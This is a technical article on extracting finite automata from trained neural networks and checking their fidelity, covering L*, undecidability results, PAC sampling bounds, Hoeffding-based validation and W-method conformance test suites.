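# Checking automata extracted from neural networks: random sampling, conformance tests and fidelity scores

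## Neural networks, extracted automata and the equivalence question

A finite automaton reads a sequence of symbols and keeps track of it with a finite number of states. A recurrent neural network (RNN) also reads its input one symbol at a time, but its memory is a vector of real numbers, often hundreds or thousands, which do not reveal what rule the network follows. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to extract automata from trained networks, aiming for a machine that behaves like the network but that a person can draw and a program can analyse completely. The analysis applies to the network only if the two behave alike. In general nobody can prove that they do, so researchers test it, and the tests differ considerably in what they establish.

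### Automata and acceptors

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a word is any finite sequence of these symbols, including the empty word ε. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of them the start state and some of them accepting states, and a transition function that gives the next state for every state and symbol. The automaton accepts a word if reading it from the start state ends in an accepting state. Its language is the set of words it accepts.

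An automaton with two states, Even and Odd, can recognize the words over the alphabet {a, b} that have an even number of a's. Even is the start state and the only accepting state. Reading an a switches the state, and reading a b leaves it unchanged. On the word abba, the automaton goes from Even to Odd, stays there for the two b's, and returns to Even, so it accepts the word.

This automaton is in the same state after aa as after bbbb, so no continuation can distinguish the two words. More generally, two words are equivalent with respect to a language if adding the same continuation to both always gives two words in the language or two words outside it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) sets out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, a language is regular, meaning that some DFA recognises it, exactly when it has finitely many equivalence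 classes. These classes are then the states of the unique smallest DFA. The language of balanced brackets is not regular, because each number of open brackets needs its own class.

A recurrent neural network (RNN) can accept or reject strings, as an automaton does. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) describes an RNN acceptor as two functions. One takes the current state vector and the next symbol and returns a new state vector; the other maps the last vector to "accept" or "reject". Formally, the acceptor is also a deterministic state machine, but it may have infinitely many states, so its language need not be regular.

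### Learning an automaton from a network's answers

Early extraction methods divided the space of state vectors into regions and treated each region as one state. A later family of methods derives from L*, an algorithm for learning regular languages in general, which Angluin (1987) published in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*. In L*, a learner puts two kinds of question to a teacher who knows the language. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a word is in the language. In an equivalence query, the learner presents an automaton, the hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a word that the hypothesis classifies wrongly.

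The learner records the membership answers in a table. Each row stands for a word that leads to some state, each column for a continuation that helps to tell states apart, and the entry records whether row word plus continuation is in the language. The version in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* runs as follows:

1. Start with ε as the only row and the only column.
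2. Extend each row word by each symbol and compare the result with the existing rows. If it matches none of them, it becomes a new row. Repeat until every extension matches a row.
3. Read off the hypothesis. The rows are its states, a symbol leads from a row to the row that matches the extended word, and a state is accepting if its row word is in the language.
4. Ask an equivalence query. On a "yes", stop. On a counterexample, a binary search along that word finds one new row and one new column, which together split a state that the hypothesis had wrongly merged. Go back to step 2.

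The notes work this through for the words over {a, b} in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. Neither ε, a nor b is in the language, so the first hypothesis has a single state and rejects everything. The teacher returns bbb, and the learner adds the row b and the column bb. The second hypothesis has two states and still rejects everything, so bbb serves as the counterexample again and adds the row bb and the column b. Now bbb matches no existing row and becomes the fourth:

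| Row word | followed by ε | followed by b | followed by bb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | no | no | no |
| b | no | no | yes |
| bb | no | yes | no |
| bbb | yes | no | no |

The third hypothesis, a ring of four states, is correct. The first fitted every answer the learner had received up to then but was wrong on infinitely many words, and only the equivalence query revealed the error.

L* needs few queries. If the smallest correct automaton has m states, the alphabet has s symbols and the longest counterexample has length ℓ, it needs at most m equivalence queries, about m log ℓ membership queries to process the counterexamples, and at most m²(1 + s) membership queries to fill the table.

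Weiss and colleagues used a trained RNN as the teacher and were, as far as they knew, the first to do so. Membership queries are then trivial to answer by running the network on the word. Equivalence queries are harder because the network can't be run on every word. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ words of up to 100 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, and infinitely many if length is unlimited.

A program can check whether two finite automata agree on all of the infinitely many possible words. It runs both automata on the same inputs and records which pairs of states they reach. There are only finitely many pairs, and if no reachable pair combines an accepting state with a rejecting one, the automata agree on every word. Marzouk points out that this check takes polynomial time. With a neural network, the search may never end, because each new word may lead to a new state vector. On a real computer,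 the vectors have finite precision, so the network is technically a finite automaton, but it can have far too many states to search. A vector of 100 32-bit numbers allows 2³²⁰⁰ states.

Weiss and colleagues call the exact equivalence problem "likely to be intractable". They instead group the network's state vectors into regions, compare the hypothesis with the resulting coarse automaton, and use the network's output to resolve any disagreement between the two. Every counterexample found this way is genuine, but they acknowledge that a "yes" does not prove equivalence. For some networks the procedure did not converge within reasonable limits and the hypothesis grew past 30,000 states, so they stopped it by time or size and kept the last hypothesis.

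An equivalence oracle is any procedure, exact or not, that stands in for the teacher here. Theirs is white-box because it reads the network's state vectors, whereas a black-box oracle uses only the network's answers.

### The disagreement rate, and fidelity as against accuracy

Write R for the network and H for the hypothesis. The words on which they differ are those in exactly one of the two languages, the symmetric difference, and exact equivalence means that this set is empty. If nobody can establish that, one can still ask how much the set matters. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, measures it with a probability distribution D over all words, the reference distribution. The disagreement rate is the total probability of the words on which the two differ:

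d(H, R) = Pr[H(w) ≠ R(w)], for a word w drawn from D.

She also shows how to replace the equivalence query with sampling. The learner draws words from D and compares the answers. It treats any difference as a counterexample, and if it finds none, it treats that as a "yes". The result then describes agreement under D, which somebody has to choose. The next section covers how many words this takes.

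The disagreement rate between a network and an automaton can depend heavily on how test words are drawn. Suppose a network trained to recognise words with an even number of a's does so perfectly up to 19 symbols but rejects every longer word. The correct two-state automaton disagrees with it on every word that has an even number of a's and at least 20 symbols, and there are infinitely many of these. If a fair coin toss before each symbol decides whether to stop, and a and b are equally likely, only about one word in a million reaches 20 symbols. Half of those have an even number of a's, so the disagreement rate is about one in two million. If the length is instead drawn uniformly from 1 to 100, the rate is 40.5%.

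The example also shows the difference between accuracy, which is agreement with the intended language (here the words with an even number of a's), and fidelity, which is agreement with the network. The two-state automaton is perfectly accurate but describes this network incorrectly. A faithful automaton would need 39 states, because it would have to count up to 19 as well as keep track of even and odd. It would reject every long word, as the network does, and so would be just as inaccurate as the network, but it would be the better automaton for someone who wants to know what the network will do.

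Weiss and colleagues trained RNNs on simple languages until they scored 100% on both training and test words, yet extraction found words that some of these networks misclassified. An extraction method that simply returned an automaton for the intended language would have hidden the fault.

### What is known about exact comparison

Most of the known results on whether an algorithm can answer the equivalence query exactly concern networks used as language models, which give each word a weight between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. In *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017) studied networks with a single recurrent layer, rational weights and the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every pair of such networks, whether both give the same weight to every word.

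Their proof uses the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program (formally, a Turing machine) ever stops. No algorithm can do this for all programs. Given a program, they construct a network that simulates it, one step per symbol, over an alphabet whose only letter is a. While the program runs, the network gives probability ½ to another a and ½ to the end of the word. If the program halts, the probabilities at that step shift to about 0.27 and 0.73. The network is therefore equivalent to a trivial one that always gives ½ and ½ if and only if the program never halts, so an algorithm for equivalence would solve the halting problem.

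A one-state automaton with probabilities on its transitions can do everything the trivial network does. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, replace the trivial network with such an automaton and show that no algorithm can decide whether a network and an automaton are equivalent either. Nor can any algorithm compute a distance between the two, since a distance of zero would mean equivalence. Their other results concern words up to a length limit, and networks that are "consistent", meaning that the weights of all finite words add up to 1.

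| Network | Compared with | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer ReLU language model | Another such network | Same weight on every word? | Undecidable | Chen and colleagues |
| One-layer ReLU language model | Probabilistic or weighted automaton | Same weight on every word? | Undecidable | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
| One-layer ReLU language model | Deterministic probabilistic automaton | Same weight on every word up to a given length? | EXP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
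| Consistent language model, any computable activation | Probabilistic automaton | Do the weights of some word differ by more than c? | Decidable | Marzouk and de la Higuera |
| Consistent language model, any computable activation | Probabilistic automaton | The same, up to a given length? | NP-hard | Marzouk and de la Higuera |

An EXP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. The length limit here is written in binary, so 31 digits allow words of a billion symbols. NP-hardness is weaker because a polynomial-time algorithm would imply P = NP, which few people expect.

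The one positive entry rests on a simple search that goes through the words one by one and adds up their weights in each model. Once the words seen so far carry more than 1 − c of the total in both models, every remaining word weighs less than c in each, so its two weights cannot differ by more than c. However, no computable function of the network's size bounds how long the search may take. Chen and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can tell which of their ReLU networks are consistent in the first place.

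No row of the table covers a plain DFA and an acceptor. A language model can be turned into an acceptor that accepts the words whose weight reaches some threshold. Marzouk and de la Higuera list the equivalence of such a "cut-point language" with a DFA among their open questions. For the ReLU class, Chen and colleagues' work seems to imply that this equivalence is undecidable. They construct, from a program, a network in which every word weighs less than 0.12 if the program never halts, and some word weighs at least 0.25 if it does. With a threshold of 0.2, the resulting acceptor is equivalent to the automaton that rejects everything exactly if the program never halts.

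These are worst-case results, and the undecidable cases need numbers of unlimited precision, so a particular trained network may be easier to check. Finite precision does not make the general problem easy, however. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that the NP-hardness result extends to finite-precision networks and to LSTMs and GRUs, the most common recurrent designs in practice, because the network in the proof does not use its memory and needs only a few bits per weight. The remaining option is testing, which can use random samples, suites of words built from the hypothesis, or a score for agreement on a chosen set.

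### What a proof about the automaton is worth

The equivalence question matters because people want to prove things about networks. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes a procedure in which L* produces hypotheses and a model checker compares each one with a specification. The model checker is a program that checks finite-state systems exhaustively, and the specification is the set of words that a correct network may accept. If the hypothesis accepts a forbidden word, one membership query shows whether the network accepts it too. If it does, the network has a real fault. Otherwise, the word is a counterexample that L* uses to improve the hypothesis.

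If instead the hypothesis passes, every word it accepts is allowed, so the network is correct if the hypothesis accepts every word the network accepts. This argument doesn't need full equivalence, but even the one-sided condition has to be checked by testing, because the network's language is unknown and possibly not regular.

If the condition fails, any forbidden word that the network accepts lies in the symmetric difference, because the hypothesis rejects it. The probability that a word drawn from D is forbidden and the network accepts it is therefore at most the disagreement rate. If that rate is one in a thousand, the network could still accept an average of one forbidden word per thousand drawn from D, despite the proof about the automaton. The proof gives no bound for words from another source.

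## Random-sampling checks and their statistical guarantee

Testing can show that a large disagreement rate d between a hypothesis and a network is unlikely, but not that d is zero. Two machines that often differ would probably have differed on some of the test words, and Angluin's sampling substitute for the equivalence query turns this reasoning into a bound.

### The chance that a bad hypothesis passes

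Choose a tolerance ε and call a hypothesis bad if its disagreement rate is above ε. Draw N words independently from the reference distribution D, run the hypothesis and the network on each, and accept the hypothesis if they never differ. On one random word, a bad hypothesis agrees with the network with probability 1 − d, which is less than 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

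Pr[a bad hypothesis passes] < (1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN).

The last step uses the fact that 1 − x is never more than e^(−x). To keep the chance of a wrong "yes" to at most δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

With ε = δ = 0.005, this gives 1,060 words. The number does not depend on the size of the network, the number of states of the hypothesis or the alphabet, so checking an automaton with three states takes as many words as checking one with three thousand. Raising the confidence by making δ a thousand times smaller adds only about 1,400 words, but halving the tolerance ε doubles N.

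The test can also reject a hypothesis that is within the tolerance, and δ does not limit the probability of this error. A hypothesis with a disagreement rate of 0.001, a fifth of the 0.005 tolerance, gets through 1,060 words without a disagreement only about 35% of the time. These rejections do little harm to L* at first, because each one supplies a counterexample, but they can prolong learning well after the hypothesis is good enough.

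### More words at every round

L* asks a new equivalence query after each correction, and each query is another opportunity for a bad hypothesis to pass. With 1,060 words every time, the failure chances over ten rounds could add up to 5% instead of 0.5%. Angluin's remedy is to enlarge the sample as the rounds go on. At round i, the learner draws

N_i = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

words, rounded up. Putting N_i into the bound e^(−εN) gives δ/2^i, so a bad hypothesis passes round 1 with probability at most δ/2, round 2 with probability at most δ/4, and so on. The sum of all these terms is δ, however many rounds there are. With ε = δ = 0.005, the numbers are:

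| Round | Words in this round | Words so far, at most | Chance that a bad hypothesis passes this round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,199 | 1,199 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 1,337 | 2,536 | 0.00125 |
| 5 | 1,753 | 7,380 | 0.00016 |
| 10 | 2,446 | 18,226 | 0.000005 |

The totals are upper limits because the learner can end a round at the first disagreement. *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mayr, 2019) gives this schedule and its proof for RNNs. *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) applies the schedule to transformers, with randomly drawn trees instead of words.

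Halving the allowance each round is one way to divide δ, and it works without knowing the number of rounds in advance. If there are at most B rounds, each can instead have an allowance of δ/B, and then needs (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + ln B) words. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) ran a variant of L* for up to 250 rounds with ε = δ = 0.005 and the halving schedule. Under that schedule, the last round needs about 35,700 words, and all 250 together need up to 4.6 million. Equal division would give the same overall guarantee with 2,164 words per round, or 541,000 in total.

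### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws, the learner does not stop at a hypothesis whose disagreement rate under D exceeds ε. This is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, where "probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε.

The parameter δ bounds the probability that a run returns a bad automaton, which is different from the probability that a returned automaton is bad. Suppose a network is so complicated that every hypothesis L* can build in the available time has a disagreement rate above ε. The learner will then almost always run out of time, but in at most a fraction δ of runs, a hypothesis will pass by luck. The guarantee holds even though every returned automaton is bad. To say how likely a particular automaton is to be good, one would also need to know how often the learner proposes good ones.

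The required number of test words is the same for every distribution D, but the conclusion holds only for the D they were drawn from. For example, the network from the previous section correctly judges whether a word has an even number of a's only up to 19 symbols. If coin tosses decide the length of the test words, the two-state automaton passes a test of 1,199 words more than 99.9% of the time. If the length is uniform between 1 and 100, it has less than a 1% chance of passing a test of ten words. Both results are correct, because the automaton is within the tolerance under the first distribution and far outside it under the second.

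The derivation also assumes that the words are independent of one another and of the hypothesis. L* uses earlier counterexamples to build each hypothesis, but the assumption still holds if each hypothesis is tested on a fresh sample, because the hypothesis is fixed before the words are drawn. If the learner reused one sample of 1,199 words in every round, it would correct the hypothesis until it fitted all of them. A large enough automaton can fit all 1,199 words and be wrong on almost all others, so passing this test would guarantee nothing about new words.

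The queries a learner makes while learning are not a random sample. Da Silva and Yovine's learner looks for grammars that describe only words with properly matched brackets, and they record how often the network accepts badly matched words during learning. A single accepted word proves that no grammar of this kind describes the network exactly. The proportion of accepted words does not give a PAC bound, however, because the learner's progress determined which words it tried. They point out that a proper estimate would need separate draws from a fixed distribution.

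Finally, the guarantee concerns total probability, not any particular word. The hypothesis and the network may differ on any set of words whose total probability is at most ε. Finding out what the network does with a particular word requires running the network on it.

### Networks that no finite automaton matches

When the network's language is regular, L* must finish, because each counterexample adds at least one state and a hypothesis with as many states as the smallest correct automaton is correct. If the language is not regular, the Myhill–Nerode theorem implies that there are infinitely many classes of words to tell apart, so every hypothesis is wrong on some word and L* can always add another state. With sampling, L* can still stop, because it only needs a hypothesis that agrees with the network on every word in one sample, but there is no advance bound on how long that will take.

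Strictly speaking, there is always an automaton within the tolerance ε, although Mayr argues that there may be none and that choosing a larger ε would therefore not necessarily help. Under any distribution, there is a length L beyond which all words together have probability less than ε. An automaton that accepts only the words up to length L that the network accepts therefore has a disagreement rate below ε. The practical problem that Mayr describes remains, because the size of this automaton can grow exponentially with L, making it too large to be useful, and L* is not guaranteed to reach a smaller one.

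Ye and colleagues ran the learner on random automata whose answers they had disturbed in various ways, so that the resulting language was generally not regular. The learner rarely accepted a hypothesis and usually continued to the limit of 250 rounds, at which point its automaton was on average about twice as large as the original. They chose this limit because, in preliminary runs, the distance between the learned and the original automaton changed little after 250 rounds.

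### Stopping early

In *Regular Inference on Artificial Neural Networks*, Mayr and Yovine (2018) proposed a version of L\* for networks that aims for an approximately correct automaton. Mayr calls the algorithm Bounded-L\* in a thesis that extends this work. The user sets ε and δ as before, and also limits the number of states and the length of words in membership queries. If a hypothesis passes its sampling test, the algorithm returns it with the usual guarantee. If the learner exceeds one of the limits, the algorithm returns the last hypothesis, which has just failed its test.

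A failed test still gives some information about the disagreement rate. Suppose the last sample had r words and the hypothesis disagreed with the network on k of them. One can ask how likely so few disagreements would be if the true rate were above some value ε′. If at most k words disagree, then there are r − k words that all agree. There are C(r, k) ways to choose those words, where C(r, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of r, and for each choice the probability of complete agreement is below (1 − ε′)^(r−k). Hence

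Pr[at most k disagreements] < C(r, k) · e^(−ε′(r−k)).

Mayr reaches the same expression from the binomial formula for exactly k disagreements. Setting it equal to δ and solving for ε′ gives the tolerance that the failed hypothesis does satisfy:

ε* = (ln C(r, k) + ln(1/δ)) / (r − k).

With ε = δ = 0.05, the sample at round 10 has 199 words. If there are five disagreements, ε* is 12.7%, meaning that the disagreement rate is at most 12.7% with 95% confidence. One disagreement would give 4.2%, which is below the original tolerance of 5% even though the hypothesis failed the test. Mayr also tries keeping ε fixed and calculating the confidence instead. For five disagreements, the bound on the failure probability is then about 150,000, which is useless. Mayr acknowledges that the bound can exceed 1.

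These figures are much worse than they need to be, because the derivation uses the probability that r − k words agree and ignores how unlikely it is that the others disagree. An exact binomial calculation for five disagreements in 199 words gives an upper limit of about 5.2% at the same confidence. Someone who has to stop early can therefore claim a considerably tighter bound than ε* from the same data.

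Mayr tested Bounded-L\* on LSTM networks trained on data from known automata. ε and δ were both 0.05 in every experiment except the first, where they varied.

| Source of the training data | Network's disagreement with that source | Limits on learning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words over {a, b} that are empty or end in a | none found | none reached | 100 runs, all of which returned the correct automaton |
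| An automaton from earlier research on RNNs | 43.0% | 10 states | 20 runs, all stopped early, with 6 different automata of 11 to 13 states |
| The same automaton, with other training data | 33.5% | query length 12 | 20 runs, all stopped early, with 11 different automata of 4 to 27 states |
| The alternating bit protocol, which numbers messages with a single bit | 24.7% | query length 5 | a 2-state automaton in runs that stopped early, and a 4-state automaton that nearly always passed |
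| A model of orders in a web shop | 1 word in 16,000 | 10 states and query length 16 | 6 different automata of 3 to 13 states |

In the second experiment, the networks had little in common with their intended language, but the automata described the networks well, with measured disagreement below 5%. All of the automata had nevertheless failed their last test, which is strict enough that a hypothesis within the tolerance can fail because of one bad word among a hundred or more. The automata have more states than the limit because the algorithm checks the limit only after building and testing a hypothesis.

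The limit on query length in the third experiment had a worse effect. All 11 automata disagreed with the network on more than 5% of the test words. Their measured disagreement never exceeded the corresponding ε*, as the theory requires, but the bound is so loose that this barely tests the theory.

Different runs of the extraction can produce different automata from the same network, which is a weakness if the automata are meant as explanations. The learner adds states based on the counterexamples it receives, and these are found by random sampling. A PAC guarantee does not prevent the variation, because many automata can lie within ε of the same network, and two of them can differ on words with a total probability of up to 2ε. Mayr regards the variation as an open problem and reports that a student project tried other rules for choosing the counterexample without clear improvement.

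A low average error does not guarantee that a network classifies a particular word correctly. The web-shop network misclassified only one in 16,000 words of its test set, yet Mayr found that it accepted an order in which the customer puts a product in the cart, empties the cart and then buys. Most of the extracted automata reject this order, which is correct for the shop but differs from what the network does. A user who relied on one of these automata would have missed the fault. Mayr found it by comparing the network with the automata on that particular order.

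### Allowing some disagreements

Rejecting a hypothesis for a single disagreement makes sense when the learner can always add a state to deal with it, but some learners can't. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, approximate networks that classify sequences of numbers, such as prices. They use register automata, which have finitely many states but can also store a few numbers and compare later inputs with them. Their learner fixes the number of states and registers, then makes random changes to a candidate and mostly keeps the ones that fit the data better. There may be no perfect candidate of that size, and the search might miss one that exists.

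Their check therefore counts disagreements. The user chooses a target agreement p, a slack γ and a failure probability δ. The check then has three steps:

1. Draw N = ln(1/δ)/(2γ²) fresh words from the reference distribution, rounded up.
2. Run the candidate and the network on all of them and count the disagreements.
3. Reject the candidate if there are more than N(1 − p) disagreements, rounded down.

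A candidate that passes is taken to agree with the network on a word from D with probability at least p − γ. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent yes-or-no outcomes falls far from its expected value. Suppose the true disagreement rate is above 1 − p + γ. The candidate passes only if the observed rate is at most 1 − p, which is more than γ below the true rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, this happens with probability at most e^(−2Nγ²), and the choice of N makes that at most δ.

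Hong and colleagues use p = 0.95 and γ = δ = 0.05. Then ln(20)/0.005 is 599.1, so the check takes 600 words and allows 30 disagreements, and a candidate that passes has an agreement of at least 0.90 with 95% confidence. The check that allows no disagreements would need only 30 words for the same guarantee, but the 600-word check rejects fewer good candidates. A candidate that disagrees with the network 3% of the time passes the 30-word check only 40% of the time and the 600-word check more than 99% of the time.

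This check needs more words because of the slack. N grows with 1/γ² here, but only with 1/ε when a single disagreement is enough for rejection. Measuring a disagreement rate to within a fixed margin also takes a number of words that grows with the inverse square of the margin. Ye and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to estimate distances between languages to within 0.0005 with 99.9% confidence, and by their formula each estimate takes about 15.2 million words.

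Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible disagreement rate and ignores that low rates fluctuate less. For 30 disagreements in 600 words, it guarantees at least 90% agreement, while an exact binomial calculation gives at least about 93%. The lemma also gives the same 90% for every candidate that passes, however far it exceeds the threshold. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the candidates that passed agreed with the network on 95.2% to 100% of the sampled words, with a median of 99.6%. For three disagreements in 600 words, which is close to the median, the exact calculation would justify about 98.7%.

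A candidate in these experiments also had to be stable. Whenever it agreed with the network on a sampled sequence, an exact algorithm looked for a slightly altered sequence that would change the candidate's answer. One such sequence was enough to reject the candidate if the network's answer did not change too. Because this check allows no failures, the simpler calculation from the beginning of this section applies. After 600 sequences without a failure, the probability that the two agree on a sequence but the candidate is unstable there is at most 0.5%, with 95% confidence. Subtracting that from the first result leaves a probability of at least 89.5% that the candidate both agrees with the network and is stable. The chances that either result is wrong add up, so the confidence in the combined result is 90%. The network may still be unstable at the same sequences.

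### Validating one candidate after another

Each of these figures is for one validation, but a rejected candidate is normally followed by another. After a rejection, Hong and colleagues add the disagreements to the training data, look for a new candidate and validate it on 600 new words, for up to ten rounds. The chances of accepting a bad candidate add up across rounds, as with L\*. With ten rounds at δ = 0.05, the bound on the total is 0.5, so a run that ends in acceptance gives 50% formal confidence that agreement is at least 0.90. If the stability condition also has a failure probability of 0.05 per round, the sum reaches 1 and there is no guarantee.

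Hong and colleagues give the correction for this. For at most B rounds, each must run at δ/B, which adds ln B/(2γ²) words per round. Ten rounds would therefore need 1,060 words each, with up to 53 disagreements allowed per round, but their experiments used 600 words.

In this case, the problem mostly affects the formal statement. A candidate with a true disagreement rate of 10% is expected to disagree on 60 of 600 words. The exact probability that it disagrees on at most 30 is about six in a million, although Hoeffding's inequality only guarantees that it is below 5%. Over ten rounds, the chance of accepting a candidate with agreement below 0.90 is therefore less than one in ten thousand, if each round uses new words.

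## Conformance-test suites and their assumption about hidden states

Random sampling chooses test words without using the hypothesis, so the words may pass through the same few states thousands of times and never reach the others. Conformance testing, which comes from the testing of circuits and communication protocols, builds its test words from the hypothesis. If the tested system gives the same answers as the hypothesis on all of these words, the two agree on every word, provided that the assumption about how many extra states the system has is correct. This result does not depend on a reference distribution.

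Every finite suite needs some assumption of this kind because it has a longest word. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, point out that a system may behave exactly like the hypothesis for that many symbols and differently afterwards. The fault domain is the set of systems that a tester considers possible. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every system in the domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the hypothesis. The usual fault domain contains all automata with at most k more states than the hypothesis.

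### The W-method

Vasilevskii (1973) and Chow (1978) independently found the classical construction, the W-method. In the version for DFAs that Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, give, the tester chooses k and prepares two sets of words:

- The state cover P contains the empty word and, for every state of the hypothesis, an access word that leads to it.
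- The characterisation set W contains the empty word and, for every two states of the hypothesis, a word that the hypothesis accepts from one of them and rejects from the other.

The suite consists of all words that start with an access word, continue with any sequence of at most k + 1 symbols and end with a word from W:

T = P · Σ^(≤k+1) · W,

where Σ is the alphabet. The access words reach every state of the hypothesis, and one further symbol takes every transition. The other k symbols look for states that the hypothesis lacks, and the words from W check where the system has arrived.

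The automaton for an even number of a's has the access words ε and a. One of its two states accepts and the other rejects, so W needs only the empty word. With k = 0, the suite is ε, a, b, aa and ab. Larger automata need longer words in W. Kocsis and colleagues use a four-state automaton for the words over {a, b} whose second-to-last symbol is a. Two of its states accept and two reject, so W needs a as well as ε to separate all four.

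Suppose that a faulty system has the state Odd and three versions of Even, which count consecutive b's. The first b leads from the first version to the second, a second b leads to the third, and a third b wrongly leads to Odd. An a leads from every version of Even to Odd, and from Odd back to the first version. This system correctly answers every word that doesn't contain bbb, but it rejects bbb, which should be accepted because it has no a's.

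The faulty system passes the five tests for k = 0. The suite for k = 1 adds ba, bb, aaa, aab, aba and abb, and the system passes these too. The suite for k = 2 has 23 words, including bbb, which the system fails. The theorem guarantees a failure at k = 2 because the faulty system has four states, two more than the hypothesis.

### Why passing proves equivalence

Suppose the hypothesis has n states, all distinguishable, and the system has at most n + k, where the system's states are those of the smallest automaton that accepts its language. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024) prove the theorem in two steps in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*.

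1. The access words followed by at most k symbols reach every state of the system. In the hypothesis, the access words lead to n different states, which the words in W tell apart. The system gives the same answers, so the access words also lead to n different states there. At most k states remain. While any are missing, at least one of them is a single symbol away from a state already reached, so k further symbols are enough to find them all.
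2. The two automata move in step. Pair each state of the system with the hypothesis state that the same word reaches. No system state has two partners. If the words u and v lead to the same system state, the system gives the same answers after both, and so does the hypothesis on all continuations in W. Since W separates all states of the hypothesis, u and v lead to the same hypothesis state. The suite has one more middle symbol than the first step needs, which extends the argument to every transition: reading a symbol always leads from one pair to another. Both states in a pair accept or both reject, because W contains the empty word. The two start states form a pair, so the automata agree on every word.

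The theorem that van Heerdt, Sammartino and Silva (2017) use in *CALF* to prove L\* correct also yields the W-method. The row words of an L\* table form a state cover, and its column words form a characterisation set if the hypothesis agrees with the table. For k = 0, the suite built from them consists of every row word, alone or with one more symbol, followed by every column word. The learner has already run the network on all of these words to fill the table, so the suite can expose a hypothesis that contradicts the table, but revealing anything new about the network requires k to be at least 1.

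### The cost of each extra state

A hypothesis with n states needs n access words and at most n − 1 words in W. With an alphabet of s symbols, the suite therefore has at most n(n − 1)(1 + s + … + s^(k+1)) words. This bound is polynomial in n for a fixed k, but each extra hidden state raises k by one and multiplies the bound by about s.

| k | Even number of a's (2 states, 2 symbols) | 10 states, 28 symbols, at most |
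|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2,610 |
| 1 | 11 | 73,170 |
| 2 | 23 | 2,048,850 |
| 3 | 47 | 57,367,890 |
| 4 | 95 | 1,606,301,010 |

The random check with ε = δ = 0.005 takes 1,060 words for either automaton.

Choosing the test words more cleverly cannot remove the exponential growth. The faulty system above used two extra states to recognise one sequence of three symbols. Similarly, for any sequence of k + 1 symbols, one can build a system with k extra states that fails only when it reads that sequence from the start state. A complete suite must therefore contain all s^(k+1) sequences somewhere, so its total length is at least s^(k+1) symbols. Vaandrager and Melse trace the difficulty to Moore, who in 1956 described machines that work like combination locks.

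### Shorter suites

Most refinements use fewer of the words that tell states apart. The Wp-method uses all of W after at most k middle symbols. After the last middle symbol, it uses only words that separate the state the hypothesis should be in from the others. The HSI-method uses such smaller sets throughout, and these must be harmonised, meaning that the sets for any two states share a word that separates them. The H-method chooses separating words while it builds the suite, so that it can reuse existing tests.

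Much of this work concerns Mealy machines, which produce an output after every symbol instead of a single verdict at the end. A tester can treat a network acceptor as a Mealy machine by reading its verdict after every symbol. Each test word then also covers all its prefixes, so the tester can drop any word that is a prefix of another.

When the machine gives an output after every symbol, the tester can also choose each next symbol based on the outputs so far. An adaptive distinguishing sequence uses this to identify the current state in a single run, though Frohme (2019), in *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences*, notes that not every machine has one. Frohme values these sequences mainly because they save resets to the start state, which can be slow when the system is a simulated device. This advantage matters less for networks, because resetting one only means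 restoring its initial state vector.

Kocsis and colleagues extend the W-method beyond deterministic automata to what they call effectful automata. They derive complete suites for non-deterministic automata, which can have several possible next states, and for weighted automata with integer weights. A weighted automaton gives each word a number, as a language model does, instead of accepting or rejecting it. These suites are complete only relative to a fault domain, so the tester still has to assume that the system belongs to that domain.

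### Counting depth instead of states

Vaandrager and Melse find the long interest in test suites that assume at most k extra states "somewhat surprising", because testers of a black box usually have no sensible way to bound its number of states. Adding one Boolean variable to a program can double that number. They instead assume that every state of the system can be reached by an access word followed by at most k symbols. This would hold if faults add states close to the ones that ordinary use reaches, however many they add.

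A second faulty version of the even-number-of-a's automaton shows the difference. It classifies every word correctly except those that begin with bbb, which it always gets wrong. It needs five states, one each for the words ε, b and bb, plus the normal Even and Odd. That is three more than the hypothesis has, so the classical theorem guarantees detection only with k = 3. However, the suite for k = 2 already contains bbb. All five states lie within two symbols of the access words ε and a, so the system belongs to the new fault domain for k = 2.

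Vaandrager and Melse prove that the suites of the W-, Wp- and HSI-methods are complete for this larger domain without any additional tests. They illustrate its size with a learned model of the FreeBSD 10.2 TCP server, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. For k = 2, the classical theorem covers systems with up to 57 states, and the new domain contains systems with up to 9,309.

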